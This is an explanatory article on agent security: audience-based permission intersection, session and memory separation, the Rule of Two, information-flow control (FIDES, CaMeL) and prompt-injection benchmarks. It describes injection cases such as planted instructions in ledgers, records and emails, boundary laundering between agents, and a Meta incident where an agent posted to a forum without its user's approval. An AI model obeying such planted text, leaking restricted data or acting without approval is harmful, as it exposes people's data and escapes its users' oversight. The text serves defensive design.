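An agent's answer can reach the wrong people even if the sender is honest, the sender's permissions are correct and no outsider has planted anything. The audience is everyone who can see the output, which often includes people other than the sender. Checking the sender's access doesn't show what those people are allowed to see.

### A finance chief's agent in a shared channel

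*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes a hypothetical chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, but some members of the channel are not. Because the agent works with the officer's permissions, it can fetch salaries and include them in an answer that everyone in the channel reads. Kolhe's retelling adds a junior analyst who asks only about the quarter's compensation budget and learns the chief executive's salary.

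If the agent used the analyst's access rights instead of the officer's, it couldn't fetch the salaries for the analyst. But if the officer asks the same question in the same channel, every check on the requester passes, because the officer is allowed to see everything the agent fetches, and the analyst still reads the answer.

South traces the gap to OAuth, the standard that lets a person give a program part of their access to a service. Its designers expected each grant of access to involve one person. According to the paper, no popular protocol supported agents shared by a group in October 2025. The paper recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will read its output.

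### Permission intersection

Permission intersection turns that recommendation into a rule: the agent may use an item only if every member of the audience may see it. If $P(r)$ is the set of items that reader $r$ may see, the usable set for an audience $A$ is

$$U(A) = \bigcap_{r \in A} P(r).$$

Suppose the shop's finance lead is allowed to see prices, orders, contracts and salaries, a clerk only prices and orders, and a contractor only prices. The finance lead opens a channel with the staff assistant, and the other two join later.

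| Members of the channel | What the assistant may use | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lead | Prices, orders, contracts, salaries | 4 |
| Finance lead and clerk | Prices, orders | 2 |
| Finance lead, clerk and contractor | Prices | 1 |

Adding a member to a channel can reduce what the assistant can discuss there, but never expand it. When the contractor joins, the assistant can no longer discuss orders there, even if the finance lead and the clerk set up the channel for that purpose.

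The rule covers everything the assistant reads to produce an answer, because an answer can reveal a contract's terms without quoting them. For example, the assistant might advise the clerk to order before March because a supplier's discount ends then. The rule is therefore stricter than some questions require. The shop's total wage bill may be harmless to share, but the assistant can't calculate it for the clerk without reading salaries. The finance lead could save the total as a separate item that clerks may see.

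The software should also count the sender as a member of the audience even when the answer goes somewhere else. Otherwise the clerk could have the assistant work on the salary file and send the result to the finance lead. The clerk would not see any salaries, but would have started work on a file they are not allowed to open.

### Checking before retrieval or redacting afterwards

Kolhe recommends applying the rule before the agent fetches anything. The software looks up who is in the channel, works out what all of them are allowed to see, and gives the agent a credential that opens only those items. The alternative is to let the agent fetch more and have a filter remove secrets from its answer, which security companies call data loss prevention.

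Checking access before giving the model data is safer than filtering its answer, because the model can't reveal a salary it never received, even if someone has planted instructions telling it to. A filter can recognise a card number or a column of salaries, but it may miss a sentence saying that the new buyer earns less than the last one.

The early check depends on correct permissions, as Kolhe acknowledges, so it wouldn't catch files that were shared by mistake. A filter on the agent's replies might still remove wrongly shared salaries, so it is worth keeping as a second check. The early check also doesn't cover information already in the agent's context. If the finance lead has discussed salaries with the agent privately, and the same session continues in the channel, the agent can repeat them without fetching anything.

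### Private replies, late joiners and old messages

When the finance lead asks about a contract in the shared channel, the assistant can post what everyone there may see and send the rest to the lead privately. This keeps the assistant useful in a channel whose members have different access rights, but the software has to produce the private answer in a separate session so that the contract isn't in the context for the channel's next question. If the assistant posts a note saying that it has sent details privately, the others learn that there are details. That hardly matters for a question about prices, but a question about planned redundancies should start in a private chat.

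The usable set depends on who can read a message, and that group can change after the assistant posts it. Suppose the assistant discusses orders with the finance lead and the clerk on Monday, and the contractor joins on Thursday. If the channel shows its history to new members, the contractor can scroll up and read the orders, which they aren't allowed to see, even though the assistant followed the rule when it posted.

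The shop could hide earlier messages from new members or start a new channel when a contractor joins, both of which are simpler than having software recheck every old answer. The same problem arises without anyone joining if all employees can search a channel, because its audience is then the whole staff. The software should calculate the intersection of permissions across everyone allowed to read the channel, not just those taking part in the conversation. If it can't tell who is allowed to read the channel, it should use only public information.

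### Do four 2025 flaws share one cause?

Kolhe sees the same failure to check recipients in four serious flaws from 2025: EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, BodySnatcher and the Slack leak through link previews. The Slack leak involved a connector published by Anthropic. After Johann Rehberger found the flaw, Anthropic archived the connector instead of repairing it.

The article's own labels don't support this for BodySnatcher, because they list the requester's identity as the unchecked element. For the other three cases they list the output's destination, but that data went to a server the attacker controlled, not to a colleague with fewer rights. None of the four cases resembles the finance chief's channel.

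| Failure | Who receives the data or gains the access | Example | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed audience | A legitimate reader who may not see that item | The finance chief's agent | Permission intersection |
| Attacker-controlled destination | Someone outside the intended audience | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, the Slack connector | Limits on where output and automatic requests can go |
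| False identity | An impostor whom the software takes for an employee | BodySnatcher | Proof of identity before the agent acts |

Permission intersection would not have stopped EchoLeak. The intended audience was one employee, who was entitled to everything Copilot fetched, so the intersection would have been that employee's full access. In BodySnatcher, the intersection would have used the administrator's rights, because the software identified the impostor as the administrator. Intersection might have reduced the damage in the Slack case, since an agent limited to what everyone in a channel may see has less to leak than one with an administrator's access.

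An owner who installed permission intersection, as the article advises, would still have been exposed to most of these attacks. Kolhe acknowledges that the flaws aren't identical, and three of them did, in a broad sense, involve a recipient that nobody had checked. Okta, where Kolhe works, published the same article with an added section recommending its own products for calculating permission intersections. Those products may well solve the problem in the finance chief's channel, but the four flaws are weak evidence of how often that problem occurs.

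### One session for several senders

Information can also pass between senders who never share a channel. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages to an agent into one session, so that an owner can start a conversation on a phone and continue it on a laptop. If the shop's manager approves the freelance photographer as a second sender, the photographer's messages join the session in which the manager has been discussing the photographer's fee. The photographer could learn about that discussion by asking what the agent has been working on.

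The owner can choose a different scope:

| Setting | Who shares a session |
|---|---|
| Main (the default) | Everyone who sends the agent direct messages |
| Per peer | Nobody; each sender has one session across channels of the same type |
| Per channel and peer | Nobody; each sender has a separate session on each channel |
| Per account, channel and peer | Nobody; the software also separates sessions by the agent's account on the channel |

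OpenClaw recommends the third setting for any inbox that several people use, and its audit command suggests separate sessions when it detects direct messages from more than one person. Setup leaves the default in place, though, and approving a sender doesn't change the scope. The software would be safer if it separated sessions automatically when the owner approved a second person.

Separate sessions keep one person's messages out of another's context, but both people still share the agent's configuration and machine. OpenClaw therefore advises owners to run separate installations for people who might attack each other. For the manager and the photographer, separate sessions are probably enough, as long as the agent's tools can't open the manager's files for the photographer.

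### Memory shared between senders

Long-term memory can undo the separation, because the agent may save a note in one person's session and load it in another's. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants designed for one user, reports such leaks through shared accounts, shared voice assistants and memory that several people contribute to. Deletion and access controls did not always work consistently for everyone sharing a memory, so a note that one person deleted might remain available to another.

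A stored note can also let the agent act in someone else's name. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) describes an assistant that saves Alice's airline login. When Bob later asks the assistant to change his flight, it finds Alice's login and may change her flight instead. The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated environment with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and modify. Agents misused another person's login mainly when memory held no login for the current user and exactly one from someone else, worded as if it belonged to the current user. Misuse nearly disappeared when memory also held the current user's own login.

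This suggests that clear wording about ownership would prevent many mistakes, but *Whose Credential Is It?* treats such wording as a second layer behind access control. Access control should come first because Bob's session does not need Alice's login. If a separate process can supply logins, the assistant should not keep them in its notes at all.

*Authorization Before Context* (2026) applies permission intersection to memory. Software records an audience for each stored item. Before each call to the model, it adds to the context only the items whose recorded audience includes everyone present. If it is unclear who is present, it adds only public items. A note from the finance lead's private session would stay out of the channel with the clerk. The same rule keeps planted hostile text from reaching anyone outside its recorded audience.

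The software uses the author labels described earlier to determine how far to trust a text, and audience labels to determine who may learn what it contains. The finance lead's note about salaries has a trustworthy author, but very few people may see it. Anyone may read a customer's public review, even though its author is untrusted. The shop's staff assistant therefore needs both labels on its notes, and it should show a summary of several notes only to people who may see all of them.

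### The March 2026 incident at Meta

In March 2026 an agent's answer at Meta contributed to exposing data to unauthorised staff, though the answer does not seem to have contained the data. The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, reported that a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

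According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an employee followed the agent's inaccurate advice, and engineers could then see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to view. The exposure lasted almost two hours, although ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says it lasted over two. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* dates the incident to 18 March, but the press article it cites places the exposure in the previous week.

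Meta confirmed the incident and said "no user data was mishandled", which doesn't contradict the reports that unauthorised employees had access. A spokesperson also said the agent took no action except to answer a question, and that the employee who replied to it knew it was a bot. But posting on the forum was an action too, and the engineer had not approved it.

Permission intersection would probably not have helped, since the harm came from what an employee did after reading the post. The incident also involved a mistake about the audience, because the agent posted its answer straight to colleagues when the engineer could have checked it privately first. If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer would have had a chance to notice the error. Even if the engineer had missed it, a review of the employee's change or a separate check on who could open the data might have prevented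 the exposure. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output, which fits the published accounts.

### Contextual integrity

Permissions determine who may see an item, but not whether it belongs in a particular answer. Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. Whether it is proper to pass on a fact depends on the setting, who sends it, who receives it and whom it concerns. For instance, an employee may tell the personnel department about a medical appointment, but a colleague arranging a meeting only needs to know that the employee is busy.

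If all 30 staff may read tickets, permission intersection lets the assistant post a weekly summary of delivery complaints in the staff channel that includes the name and address of the neighbour who took in a parcel. The staff don't need those details to understand that the courier keeps leaving parcels at the wrong door, and the neighbour never agreed to appear in the shop's records.

### An assistant in a group chat

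In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this kind of judgement in group chats. They generated 562 workplace conversations in which an assistant spoke for one employee. Its memory held both private facts, such as a health condition, and useful preferences, such as a wish to avoid extra shifts. Each conversation ended with a reasonable question from a colleague. A good answer would use the preference and leave out the private reason for it.

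To measure the effect of the group, the researchers ran similar tests in which they told the model that only the person asking would see the reply. Both versions included a note on who should not receive the sensitive information.

| Model | Leaked in a one-to-one reply | Leaked in a group reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0% | 63.4% |
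| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.9% |

All seven models except Llama 3.1 8B leaked more in the group. In a further test without extra privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of conversations. The strictest instructions reduced this to 9.3%, but also lowered the share of answers that used any of the helpful information from 82.0% to 65.8%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions about the same conversations, such as who was taking part and whether a fact was suitable for the whole group. The Llama models often lost track of who was there. The two strongest models usually either misjudged whether the fact was suitable for the group, or answered all the questions correctly and leaked anyway. Telling a capable model who is present may therefore not be enough to prevent leaks. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers counted any disclosure of the private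 facts as a leak, so the percentages don't predict how often real colleagues would object.

### Several users sharing one system

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that share an agent system to make decisions, such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. Each fact in its 265 scenarios has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may see it. The users cooperate, nobody attacks the system, and each task has a solution that respects both labels. The study tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and gave them strong instructions to protect privacy.

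| Arrangement | Unneeded facts shared, average | Restricted facts that reached a wrong user | Needed facts gathered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the data | 36.8% | 100%, by definition | 91–99% |
| One agent per user, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 11–25% | 55–87% |
| One agent per user, messaging each other directly | 19.0% | 10–34% | 45–69% |

The researchers assigned the 100% rather than measuring it, because every user talks to the same agent, which holds all users' data and has no permission checks. The other figures in that column are more informative because each agent started with only its own user's data and had to decide what to tell the others.

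Between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed in some way, depending on the model and arrangement, but that includes runs in which the system kept every secret and overlooked one fact it needed. The leak rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on who may see a fact in only 80.6% of cases, which suggests that some of the norms are open to dispute. Even so, leaks were common although the users were cooperative and the models were current and had been told to be careful.

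Shared memory made the exposure worse. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, where each user had their own agent, 14.9–28.0% of restricted facts reached the wrong user without memory, depending on the privacy instructions. The share rose to 35.6–50.0% when the agents had both private notes and a shared store. The agents sent fewer improper messages because they could read the facts in the store instead. They also gathered more of what the tasks required, a benefit the owner loses by removing shared memory.

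Software could prevent many of these leaks by enforcing labels on who may see each fact, if each fact is stored separately with its label. It can't decide as easily which facts a task needs. When a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had all the data, it shared 0.2% of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task. But it shared 35.7% of the private details attached to facts it needed, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. The neighbour's address is a private detail attached to a needed fact, because it comes in the same sentence as the complaint.

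One defence, PrivacyChecker, splits the privacy judgement into explicit steps and filters the agent's output. It reduced the single agent's sharing of unneeded facts from 24.8% to about 6%, but the proportion of needed facts the agent gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9%. Gupta and colleagues had more success when they supplied a version of each fact without the private detail and marked what was private. They call this an idealised condition, because someone has to know in advance what the task requires. The owner often knows this for a task that repeats every week. The shop's ticket system could give the assistant only the order number, the date and the type of complaint, so that the neighbour's name would never reach the model.

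## Dividing agents by sender and audience

The shop's staff assistant reads customers' emails, can open personnel files and can write to any address, sometimes all in one session. Checks on senders and audiences make this combination harder to exploit, but the assistant still has all three abilities. Segmentation splits the abilities among sessions or agents, so an attacker who takes over one session or agent gains little.

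### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Vendors usually fixed the flaws Willison lists by blocking the way data could leave. But an owner who connects tools from several vendors can recreate the combination without noticing, and no single vendor can prevent that. A single GitHub connector had all three features: it could read public issues that anyone could file, open private code, and submit proposed changes that carried the data out.

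Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, also covers agents that change things. Meta took the form of the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. The Chromium guideline dates from 2019 and, as Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes it, lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

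- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in a single session should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check. Meta presents this as a rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

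To stop a spam message from getting Email-Bot to forward the inbox, its owner can remove any one of the three properties:

| Properties kept | What the owner restricts | What happens to the attack | What the bot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Senders: the bot reads mail only from trustworthy people | The planted text never reaches the model | Help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | Data: the bot has no access to the real inbox or other sensitive systems | The model may obey, but has nothing worth forwarding | Most of its job |
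| A and B | Recipients: the bot writes only to trusted people, unless a human has checked the draft | The model may obey, but the message doesn't go out | Write to new people by itself |

The shop can't use the first method for its customer-service mailbox, which has to accept mail from strangers. The third method is less of a burden for the shop, because most of the staff assistant's output goes to colleagues.

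Meta's other examples include a public travel assistant, which keeps properties A and B. It asks the customer to confirm every booking and can't visit web addresses it has constructed. An internal coding agent keeps B and C, and its owner filters everything it reads by author. An internal agent can still have property A, which fits what happened to Copilot and Agentforce.

### Objections to the rule

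Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected to calling the pair A and C safe, because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

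Ayzenberg's reply preserves the rule, but makes it depend on what the owner considers sensitive. Suppose the shop's agent holds no customer records and can only reserve stock for visitors. An owner thinking about privacy would say that it lacks B, but a hostile visitor could have it reserve every kettle in the week before Christmas. The owner should therefore ask how much harm each tool could do at worst, whether or not it touches private data.

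Meta also says the rule doesn't deal with an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, or less serious results of injection such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a person confirms a warning without reading it. Meta expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, including background work where nobody is available to approve anything.

Even with these gaps, dividing an agent's abilities is a better foundation than relying on a model or a filter to resist hostile text. An attacker can reword a message until it gets past a model or filter, but rewording can't give the model a tool that its session doesn't have. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90% of the time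 against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero. Fixed attacks beat spotlighting, Hines and colleagues' method for marking untrusted text, 28% of the time, while automated attacks that could adapt beat it 99% of the time.

### What an owner can divide

| What the owner divides | What this keeps apart | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | The text of different conversations | Shared memory, files and credentials |
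| Credentials | The records and systems that each session can open | Text that a session with few rights passes to one with more |
| Data stores | Records that one careless search could otherwise mix | Whatever an agent with access to both stores copies |
| Agents | Instructions, tools and memory | Messages between the agents, and files on a machine they share |
| Whole installations | Settings, logins and, ideally, machines | Messages through outside channels, and any account that both installations use |

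Each division leaves a gap if the owner neglects the others. Two agents with separate instructions that share an order-system account can open the same orders. Two installations on separate machines have the same problem if the owner gives both the same password.

OpenClaw advises people who might attack each other to use separate gateways. A gateway is the program that holds an installation's settings, checks logins and routes messages to agents. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one owner or one mutually trusting team per gateway. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, including users who are hostile to each other.

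Giving each user a separate agent on the same gateway doesn't isolate users from each other by default. Unless the owner confines an agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment, it can list, read and search every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts, and send messages to those agents. Agents outside the sandbox can still read the sandboxed agent's transcripts. The session key directs a message to the right conversation but doesn't establish who may read that conversation. Agents can also run commands on the gateway's machine without approval by default, so someone who steers one agent could probably reach another agent's files.

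Owners can tighten most of these settings, but OpenClaw treats its internal controls as guardrails for colleagues. For hostile users, it recommends separate gateways and credentials, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate operating-system accounts. This seems right, because its documentation describes the typical failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and with one shared gateway, every setting has to be correct. The shop's 30 staff can reasonably share a gateway, but its public support agent should have a separate one.

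### Redesigning the shop

The first step is to limit what the support agent can access. When a customer logs in, the website gives the agent a credential that opens only that customer's orders. A visitor who hasn't logged in can ask about the catalogue and the returns policy. A customer who takes control of the agent can read their own order history but not anyone else's, and the refund function still enforces its limits.

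Such a customer might still persuade the agent to promise them a discount. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a partial remedy, using a chatbot that quotes car prices as an example. The customer's request determines what the agent looks up, but the software removes the customer's words from the context before the model writes its reply, so the model sees the price without the plea for a discount. This works for questions about prices and stock, but not for complaints, where the reply has to address what the customer wrote.

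The second step is to add a reader for outside email. The reader is a language model without tools, memory or access to customer records. A program opens a new session for each email and accepts only an order number and one of six categories from the reader: late or missing parcel, damaged item, wrong item, return, change to an order, or other. Ordinary code checks that the order exists and that the category is on the list. If either check fails, or the category is "other", a member of staff reads the email.

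**Step 3 keeps outsiders' text away from the staff assistant.** The assistant loses access to the mailbox, tickets, chat transcripts and web pages. It receives the two values and looks up the order. The lookup should return only the product, price, dates and delivery status, because customers can also type into the name, address and gift-message fields, and ForcedLeak started in a similar form field.

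**Step 4 limits what the assistant can do and whom it can tell.** The assistant acts with the requester's rights and writes only to staff, under the audience checks from the previous section. Customers receive standard messages that the order system fills in.

| | Support agent | Email reader | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can message it | Any website visitor | Nobody directly; a program gives it one email at a time | The 30 staff |
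| Whose text it reads | The visitor's | Any outsider's | Mostly the shop's own |
| Data | Catalogue and policies; the logged-in customer's orders | The email | Order facts, and files that the requester may open |
| Tools | Open a return; refund up to £50; pass a ticket to staff | None | Refund within the requester's rights; edit listings; post to staff |
| Audience | That visitor | Code that checks two values | Staff who may see everything the answer draws on |

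On a strict reading, the support agent still breaks the Rule of Two, because it reads untrusted text, opens private data and can pay refunds. But the untrusted text and the private data belong to the same customer. The shop could still lose up to £50 per order, within its daily limit, and the manager can decide to accept that loss.

### Why the reader doesn't write a summary

Having the reader summarise each email in a sentence or two might seem more useful, but it would let customers' claims reach the staff assistant. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and that the operations manager has already approved a £900 refund. An accurate summary would include both claims. The staff assistant would read that a manager had approved £900, in text from another of the shop's own agents, and might issue the refund. An attacker who managed to control the reader could also choose the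 summary's exact words.

With fixed fields, the assistant receives "damaged item" and an order number. If the shop has 50,000 orders on file, the reader can send $6 \times 50{,}000 = 300{,}000$ different messages, or about 18 bits, and none of them is an instruction. The attacker can still make the reader choose the wrong category or name another customer's order. Refunds should therefore go only to the card used to pay for the order, and a person should confirm any unusual ones.

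The fields leave out much of what customers say. A kettle that gave someone an electric shock goes into the same category as one with a dented box. An email about two problems gets only one category, and a customer who forgot the order number has to wait for a person. A warehouse worker who asks for a summary of the week's delivery complaints now gets a count of late parcels, which doesn't show that the courier keeps leaving them with the same neighbour.

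The manager can recover some of this by adding fields, starting with a yes-or-no field for injury or fire that sends the email straight to a person. Each extra field gives an attacker a little more influence, but a free-text field would let attackers pass their own text through, which the reader was meant to prevent. To find out why something keeps happening, a member of staff should read some of the original emails.

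### Permissions that shrink during a session

The redesigned assistant still reads some text from outsiders, because suppliers wrote parts of the contracts that buyers ask about. The shop could build another reader for contracts, but a long legal document doesn't fit well into fixed fields. Instead, the shop can let the assistant read a contract and then restrict the assistant's permissions for the rest of the session.

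Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. The owner lists in advance which events trigger it and which permissions each event removes. Permissions can only shrink during a task, so work that needs a removed permission has to start as a new, separately authorised task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night:

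1. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post one result to the finance channel. These permissions last ten minutes.
2. The agent fetches the report, which the policy classes as protected. The software holds the report back from the model while it closes the routes to the processor and the support desk. It releases the report only after every part of the system has confirmed the change.
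3. The agent reads the ledgers. One entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the software refuses, and a separate network control would block a direct connection too.
4. The agent posts its result. The finance channel receives a status and some totals in a fixed format with no free text.

The order of the second step matters most. If the model received the report before the route closed, it could send the data out. The program would therefore remove the assistant's ability to issue refunds, change listings and post to staff channels before giving it any text from the shop's contracts. The buyer could still get an answer, but would need a new session to issue a refund. Contract text could enter that session only with its restrictions attached.

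Meta's Rule of Two allows a similar one-way switch. An agent can browse the web first and open internal systems later, if it loses the ability to communicate at that point. It should also lose any tools that change important things, since the web page's text is still in its context and could contain instructions to issue a refund as well as to leak data.

Silverlock presents a reference design without measurements and acknowledges that a broad policy will block harmless actions along with hostile ones. The ratchet also can't stop a leak through a destination that stays open. It assumes that each task runs under one person's authority, fixed at the start. Silverlock argues that nobody can yet build complete access control for an agent that serves a whole channel, and suggests either separating the work by person or limiting the agent to what everyone may see.

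### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control puts author and audience labels, like those described earlier, on each piece of data and checks them before the agent acts. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft and called it FIDES. If the agent combines items $x$ and $y$, the result counts as untrusted if either item was, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

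$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y.$$

Two policies use these labels. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The second lets it send data to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The second policy is permission intersection, applied when the agent sends data instead of when it fetches it.

With labels alone, a single outside email would block most of an agent's later actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner, the model that chooses the tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the three newest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The software stores the emails and gives the planner only a name for them. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the emails stored under that name. The software stores the summary under another name,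 and the planner sends it to the colleague without reading it.

A planted instruction can spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add another step, because the planner never receives it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces this arrangement to the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Free text can cross a boundary safely as long as no model with tools reads it on the other side.

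Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have the second model answer only yes or no, which limits an attacker to one bit of influence. This restriction follows the same idea as the shop's six categories, but the experiments didn't include it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in four simulated workplaces. Without protection, the agent carried out 152 injections. With FIDES and its policies, it carried out none, after the researchers had inspected and discounted three that the benchmark counted as successes. Adding the policies to an ordinary agent without hiding any text also reduced the number to zero. The table shows how many tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking:

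| Simulated environment | No protection | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel booking | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the completion rate fell sharply, from about 84% without protection to 50% with FIDES. Hiding the text raised the rate by eight percentage points compared with the policies alone. Travel was the exception, because many of its tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often had trouble working with stored names. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Both models are now old, so the drop would probably be smaller with current ones.

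A better model can't complete all the tasks that fail under FIDES, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to block. An owner who wants an agent to pay invoices as written has to either let the invoice's author influence payments or have a person approve them.

The zero also needs some caution, because the researchers labelled every field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, which ensured that the labels were right. In a real company, someone has to decide which fields outsiders can write in, and might miss one, such as the gift message. But the guarantee doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, so the adaptive attacks that defeated the 12 published defences should matter much less here.

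### Handoffs between trust zones

Securing each agent separately doesn't secure the connections between them. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with CaMeL, another design that keeps untrusted text away from the planner. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, processes the data. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

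The researchers connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator received a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator passed the summary to a notification agent. The first two agents followed their plans. But the coordinator had included the summary in its instructions to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. It sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to an outside address.

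Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next agent as a trusted request. An allowlist of recipients would have stopped this email, but the planted text could have contained a different request. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions.

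In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from protecting the agents individually, and multi-CaMeL closed a remaining gap that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

The same separation works for the shop. The program that connects the reader to the staff assistant writes a fixed instruction, such as "prepare a refund proposal", and attaches the order number and category as data. If the team leader who approves the refund wants to see the original email, the program adds a link to it that people can open but the assistant cannot.

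The owner also has to look for unplanned handoffs. If the shop ran the reader and the staff assistant on one OpenClaw gateway with default settings, the assistant could search the reader's sessions and find the customer's original email. By default, OpenClaw also lets agents with a messaging tool write to other conversations and chat services. The shop would need to turn off both kinds of access or run the reader on a separate gateway.

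Information sent back to the public zone also needs limits. The support agent has to learn the outcome when it passes on a request for a refund above £50. A free-text reply from the staff assistant might include the kettle's purchase price or a colleague's opinion of the customer, and the support agent could repeat either in the chat. A reply of "approved", "declined" or "a colleague will contact you" gives the customer what they need.

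## What the restrictions cost and when they can be loosened

The redesigned shop is harder to attack, but some of its work is now slower or worse. A customer who forgets an order number has to wait for a person, and the staff assistant can no longer explain why parcels go missing. The owner has to decide how much of this to accept, and the answer changes as models improve.

### The argument for restricting senders

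The case for limiting who may message an agent has three premises:

1. Models sometimes obey injected text.
2. An attacker needs a route to the model, meaning some way to put text in front of it.
3. Restricting senders closes routes.

If all three are true, restricting senders lowers the risk. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the reduction is. That depends on how often the model obeys, which other routes stay open, and who really controls the accounts on the list.

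### How well current models resist injection

Models obey injected text much less often than they used to. In October 2025, the adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* still beat most published defences almost every time. Developers have since trained models against automated attackers that also adapt.

Many of the published results come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It ran a contest in which people tried to hijack agents without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model was vulnerable. The paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and UK and US government institutes, so the work isn't fully independent of the companies whose models Gray Swan tests.

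Gray Swan turned contest attacks into a benchmark, and developers quote the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's July results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives September results, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports later results from Gray Swan's website.

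| Model | Attack succeeds in one try | Within 15 tries | Extra safeguards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Not stated | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Not stated | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Not stated | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% | Not stated | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% | On | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 2.3% | Not stated | iAfrica |
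| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not given | 94.3% | Not stated | iAfrica |

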